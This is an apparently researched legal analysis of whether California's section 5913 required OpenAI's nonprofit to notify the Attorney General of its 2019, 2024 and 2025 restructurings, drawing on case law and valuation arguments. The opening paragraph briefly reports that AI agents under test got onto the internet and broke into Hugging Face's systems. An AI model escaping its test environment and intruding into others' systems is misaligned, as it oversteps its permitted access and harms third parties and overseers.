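Both sets of critics were also reacting to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta's office investigated, and in mid-November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, as the California Department of Justice announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

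The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims for unfair competition and public nuisance, not under charity law. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also accuses OpenAI of answering the Attorney General's subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. The Attorney General's office might have been able to get some of the subpoenaed information through the MOU, which commits OpenAI to regular meetings with the office and to "timely information about its operations".

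## Whether section 5913 covers OpenAI

OpenAI, Inc. had to notify the Attorney General under section 5913 only if the section covers a nonprofit formed in Delaware and OpenAI disposed of all or substantially all of its assets. The wording of the Corporations Code suggests that the section doesn't cover Delaware nonprofits. If it does, OpenAI probably had to give notice in 2025 and may have had to in 2019.

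### Delaware nonprofits and the word "corporation"

Section 5913 is in Part 2 of California's nonprofit corporation law, where "corporation" means a nonprofit public benefit corporation under section 5046 of the Corporations Code. Section 5060 defines that as a corporation organized under Part 2 or subject to it through section 5003. Apart from some corporations that predate 1980, section 5003 includes only those that a specific provision makes "expressly subject" to the law. OpenAI is a "foreign corporation", which section 5053 defines separately, so section 5913 covers it only if some provision expressly makes it subject to Part 2.

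Section 5913 contains no such provision, but nearby sections explicitly mention foreign nonprofits. Public.Law's text of section 5914, on health facilities, is one example. Another is section 6010, reproduced in the Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in California*, which lets a public benefit corporation merge with certain bodies without the Attorney General's consent. It lists another public benefit corporation and a foreign nonprofit corporation separately. If the first term already included foreign charities, the second would be unnecessary.

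Section 2115 also requires some companies incorporated outside California to follow a list of California rules, including some on sales of assets. It applies to companies that do more than half their business in California and have a majority of their voting securities held by Californians. Section 6910 applies the general chapter on foreign corporations to nonprofits but excludes section 2115, according to the 2009 text published by Justia. Lawmakers therefore chose not to use section 2115 to apply California's asset-sale rules to nonprofits incorporated elsewhere but based in California.

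The closest precedent is the Supreme Court of California's *Greb v. Diamond Internat. Corp.* (2013). Walter Greb and his wife sued Diamond, a dissolved Delaware company, over his exposure to asbestos. Delaware allows such suits for three years after a company dissolves, and the couple had missed that deadline. They argued that California law, which sets no similar limit, governed Diamond because the company had "organized" under it by registering to do business in the state. The court rejected this reading because it would subject every foreign (out-of-state) company registered in California to all of the state's company law, and would leave the provisions that expressly mention foreign companies with almost no purpose. It concluded that the legislature meant its general corporate statutes to apply to foreign corporations "only as specifically provided in those statutes".

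*Greb* was about the law for business corporations, so it doesn't settle the meaning of section 5913. But the scope provision in that law is very similar to section 5003. Both cover corporations "organized under" their respective laws, and cover others only where a provision expressly includes them. OpenAI registered to do business in California in 2016, but after *Greb* it would be hard to argue that registration was enough to bring it under section 5913.

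A supporter of the wider reading could start from the phrase "subject to Part 2". Some provisions of Part 2 apply to foreign nonprofits, so perhaps those nonprofits count as public benefit corporations for all of Part 2. *Greb* is a problem for this argument too, because the argument would again make the express mentions of foreign nonprofits pointless. An older argument, based on the state constitution, is no longer available because voters repealed the relevant clause six years before the legislature enacted section 5913. Until its repeal in 1972, the clause barred foreign corporations from doing business in California on better terms than domestic ones, and in 1986 an appeals court used that history to apply a corporate statute to a foreign company.

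### Whether the regulation changes the answer

The California Attorney General's regulations provide the best support for the wider reading. Section 328.1, which contains the 75% test, is about transactions by a "charitable corporation or trust". "Charitable corporation" is a term from the Supervision Act, and under section 12582.1 of the Government Code it includes foreign charities such as OpenAI. The California Office of Administrative Law likewise described the regulation as clarifying a duty of "charitable corporations and trusts". If the term has the same meaning in the regulation as in the Act, the Attorney General's office seems to assume that foreign charities must send section 5913 notices.

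But section 328.1 defines "substantially all" for notices given "pursuant to" section 5913, so the definition depends on the statute already requiring the notice. Section 329 of the same regulations, headed "Public Benefit Corporations," lists section 5913 among the rules about them. A California agency also can't use a regulation to widen the statute it is interpreting.

The Attorney General could reply that section 328.1 doesn't depend on section 5913 for its authority. The note below the rule cites the Probate Code and sections 12586 and 12587 of the Supervision Act as authority, and lists section 5913 only as a reference. His powers under the Supervision Act might let him require foreign charities to report large asset sales, but section 328.1 doesn't impose that requirement. It only defines a phrase and sets a standard for waivers, and the statutes still determine who must give notice.

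Lawmakers have used the Supervision Act's definition when they wanted to reach foreign charities. The Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004 used it to impose audit and reporting requirements on them, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Foreign Corporations and the Application of California Nonprofit Laws*. Section 5913 doesn't use that definition.

### The internal affairs doctrine

A California statute that covers foreign corporations can still conflict with the internal affairs doctrine, which holds that only the state of incorporation should regulate a corporation's relations with its own directors, officers and shareholders. Otherwise, the corporation could face conflicting demands from different states.

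Justice Boren (2012), in *Lidow v. Superior Court*, described a limit on the internal affairs doctrine. Alexander Lidow was the chief executive of International Rectifier, a Delaware company based in California. He said the company had forced him out for complaining, among other things, that investigators were intimidating its employees in Japan. The trial court applied Delaware law, which would have barred his wrongful termination claim, but the Court of Appeal reversed. It reasoned that choosing a chief executive is normally an internal matter, but punishing one for reporting possible wrongdoing affects the public, and California had a vital interest in preventing it.

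The doctrine does not apply when another state has "a more significant relationship" to the parties and the transaction. Boren drew on earlier cases to illustrate this exception. California could apply its own law to insider trading at a Delaware company based in the state, because the law protected the public securities market. It had no such interest in whether an Illinois insurer paid dividends to its policyholders. The opinion also quotes a standard legal treatise that treats mergers and reorganizations as internal matters but allows other states' laws to govern transfers of property. OpenAI's recapitalization had elements of both a reorganization and a property transfer.

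The nonprofits' *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) relies on *Lidow*. It accepts that Delaware law governs matters such as OpenAI's bylaws and board meetings, but argues that California has the closer connection to the charitable trust over OpenAI's assets, because the nonprofit built up those assets while based and operating in California. This is a good argument for the Attorney General's general power to protect the assets, but it doesn't help much with section 5913. As the Supreme Court of California explained in *Greb*, a court has to choose between two states' laws only if the California statute covers the foreign corporation. Lidow didn't have this problem, because his claim came from common law and didn't depend on a statutory definition of "corporation".

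OpenAI's lawyers didn't argue any of this. A footnote in their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) describes the scope of Bonta's authority, the internal affairs doctrine and the choice between California and Delaware law as matters "not profitably addressed" while OpenAI was cooperating with both attorneys general. The lawyers conceded none of these points, so OpenAI could still raise them in a later dispute. The petition's section on jurisdiction doesn't discuss the Code's definition of "corporation" either.

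### The 2019 transfer

If section 5913 covers OpenAI, the next question is whether OpenAI disposed of substantially all of its assets. The petition argues in two sentences that moving the nonprofit's operations into the capped-profit company in 2019 was a transfer of assets, and that OpenAI "should have" reported it to the Attorney General under section 5913.

The petitioners call the new structure "technically acceptable" because the nonprofit's board controlled the company that received the assets, and they don't say that the transfer itself was plainly illegal. They also quote a 2024 article by three scholars of nonprofit law, Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, who described the process as "painstakingly structured" to protect the nonprofit's charitable and tax-exempt status. OpenAI could keep that status even if it failed to send a notice.

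OpenAI answered that the nonprofit received fair market value, that it announced the change publicly, and that it reported the change to the Attorney General's office. Fair value is relevant to the charge that OpenAI diverted charitable assets, but section 5913 requires notice whatever the price. The section also has no exception for transfers to a company that the charity controls.

To show that OpenAI had reported to the Attorney General, its lawyers cited an annual registration renewal dated 30 November 2020, more than 20 months after OpenAI announced the capped-profit company on 11 March 2019. They didn't claim that OpenAI had given advance notice. A notice sent 20 days before a transfer lets the Attorney General ask questions, negotiate or go to court while the charity still owns the property. By the time of the 2020 filing, the new company had taken $1 billion from Microsoft, and undoing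 the transfer would have meant unwinding that investment too.

It is harder to say whether the transfer reached 75% of the nonprofit's assets. In 2019 the 75% threshold was still informal guidance. The petition gives no total value for what the nonprofit owned or transferred, and OpenAI's lawyers mentioned an independent valuation without giving the amount.

The answer could also depend on whether the assets are measured by market value or book value. Employees are not property, so moving them wouldn't count, but moving the technology they had built would. By early 2019 this included GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and software that could play the video game Dota 2 at a high level. Accounts usually leave out most of the value of technology that an organization develops itself, so these systems may have had a high market value but almost no book value. If the nonprofit kept most of its cash,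 the transfer could have been under 75% of its assets by book value and well over 75% by market value. Today, meeting the threshold by either measure is enough to require notice. Settling the question would require the 2019 valuation and the balance sheets in the nonprofit's tax returns.

Elon Musk's lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, also concerns what OpenAI did with its early assets. But a court can decide his charitable-trust claim without deciding whether section 5913 required OpenAI to give notice.

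### The December 2024 plan

OpenAI never carried out its December 2024 plan, so no notice was required. But the plan raises the question of whether a charity disposes of an asset when it gives up control of a company.

Buyers usually pay more per share when the shares let them run a company, and the extra amount is called a control premium. Public Citizen estimated that control of OpenAI was worth at least $30 billion, almost a fifth of the $157 billion at which investors valued the company in October 2024. If someone would pay that much for control, it is natural to call control an asset, and a charity that gives it up has disposed of something valuable.

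The wording of section 5913 makes this less certain because it mentions only assets, while section 5914 expressly covers transfers of control over health facilities. But OpenAI's nonprofit held its control through property, since it owned the company that managed the capped-profit business. Transferring or canceling that interest could count as disposing of an asset.

Control alone might still not have reached 75% of the value of the nonprofit's assets. If control was worth $30 billion, it would have reached 75% only if everything else the nonprofit owned was worth $10 billion or less. But the nonprofit was also going to exchange its profit stakes for shares, and a related exchange counts toward the same total. Control and the profit stakes together were probably nearly everything the nonprofit owned.

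In February 2025, Musk's group offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Altman rejected the offer at once, but the *Petition for Attorney General Action* describes it as setting a floor for the assets' value. OpenAI called the bid a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising, and said it would be irrelevant anyway because the revised plan involved no change of control. The bid is a weak floor because Musk was a competitor and his lawyers said he would withdraw it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. But it does give some idea of how far market value might be from book value, since it was more than 5,000 times the $18.5 million in assets that the nonprofit's latest public filing had shown a year earlier. Because the bid covered all the assets together, it doesn't help to separate the value of control from the value of the stakes.

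### The 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI's description of the revised plan is the best evidence that the plan involved a disposal. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would "exchange its current economic interests" for a substantial equity stake in the PBC, and in the same letter they called those interests the nonprofit's principal charitable assets. "Exchanges" is one of the verbs in section 5913, according to the text on Public.Law.

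The lawyers also said that the recapitalization was "not a sale or a conversion, or anything of the kind". They were answering the petition's claim that the nonprofit itself would become a business, and they didn't mention section 5913. But OpenAI could use the same point to argue that the nonprofit only received new securities for an investment it already had. The capped-profit company changed its legal form, but the nonprofit owned part of the same business before and after, and it kept control throughout.

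But the terms changed as well as the form. The nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps and received ordinary shares and a warrant in return. That was an exchange of assets, whether or not the price was fair, and section 5913 covers exchanges as well as sales.

The 75% test is probably easier to apply here than in 2019. Press reports in January 2025 valued the stake under discussion for the nonprofit at $30 billion. If the nonprofit's old stakes were worth that much, it would have needed more than $10 billion in other assets to stay below 75%. If they were worth $130 billion, the reported value of the shares it received, it would have needed more than $43 billion. The $18.5 million in the earlier filing is far below both figures, though the nonprofit may have acquired other assets before October 2025.

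The control-premium argument could help OpenAI here. If control is a separate asset worth $30 billion, and the nonprofit kept it, then the stakes it exchanged were only 50% of its assets at the lower valuation and 81% at the higher one. But the nonprofit arguably exchanged its control too. It had run the old company through a wholly owned manager, and it now runs the PBC through its Class N shares. If those are different assets, the exchange covered almost all of the nonprofit's assets.

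The petition also compares OpenAI with the nonprofit health companies that became businesses in the 1990s, such as Blue Cross of California. OpenAI objected that no conversion of the nonprofit was planned, and that the earlier cases relied on statutes that don't apply to it, citing section 5914. That section does cover only health facilities, but it doesn't explain the Blue Cross settlement, where the pressure came from a different official who had the power to refuse the conversion. OpenAI's broader point still holds, because section 5913 gives the Attorney General no such power. But the comparison is mainly about what should happen to charitable assets, and the objection doesn't affect whether OpenAI owed a notice.

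### If the foundation later sells its shares

A future sale for cash would be a simpler test because the shares would clearly leave the charity. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation owns $130 billion in PBC shares and $10 billion in other assets, and it sells $110 billion of the shares in one deal to pay for grants. That is 79% of its assets by market value. A California charity would have to give notice unless the sale was in the usual course of its activities. Foundations often sell investments, but a one-time sale of most of a foundation's main holding would be hard to describe as usual.

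Now suppose it sells $11 billion of shares every quarter on a stock exchange. Each sale is about 8% of its original assets. The buyers are strangers to one another and no sale depends on the next, so two of the factors in section 328.1 favor treating the sales separately. But the list of factors is not exhaustive. If the board had approved the whole program in advance, the Attorney General could reasonably treat it as a single transaction, and the notice would be due 20 days before the first sale.

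If section 5913 doesn't cover Delaware nonprofits, the foundation could sell without sending the notice that section requires or, apparently, the 21-day notice in the MOU. The Attorney General might still hear about the sale at one of his office's regular meetings with OpenAI.
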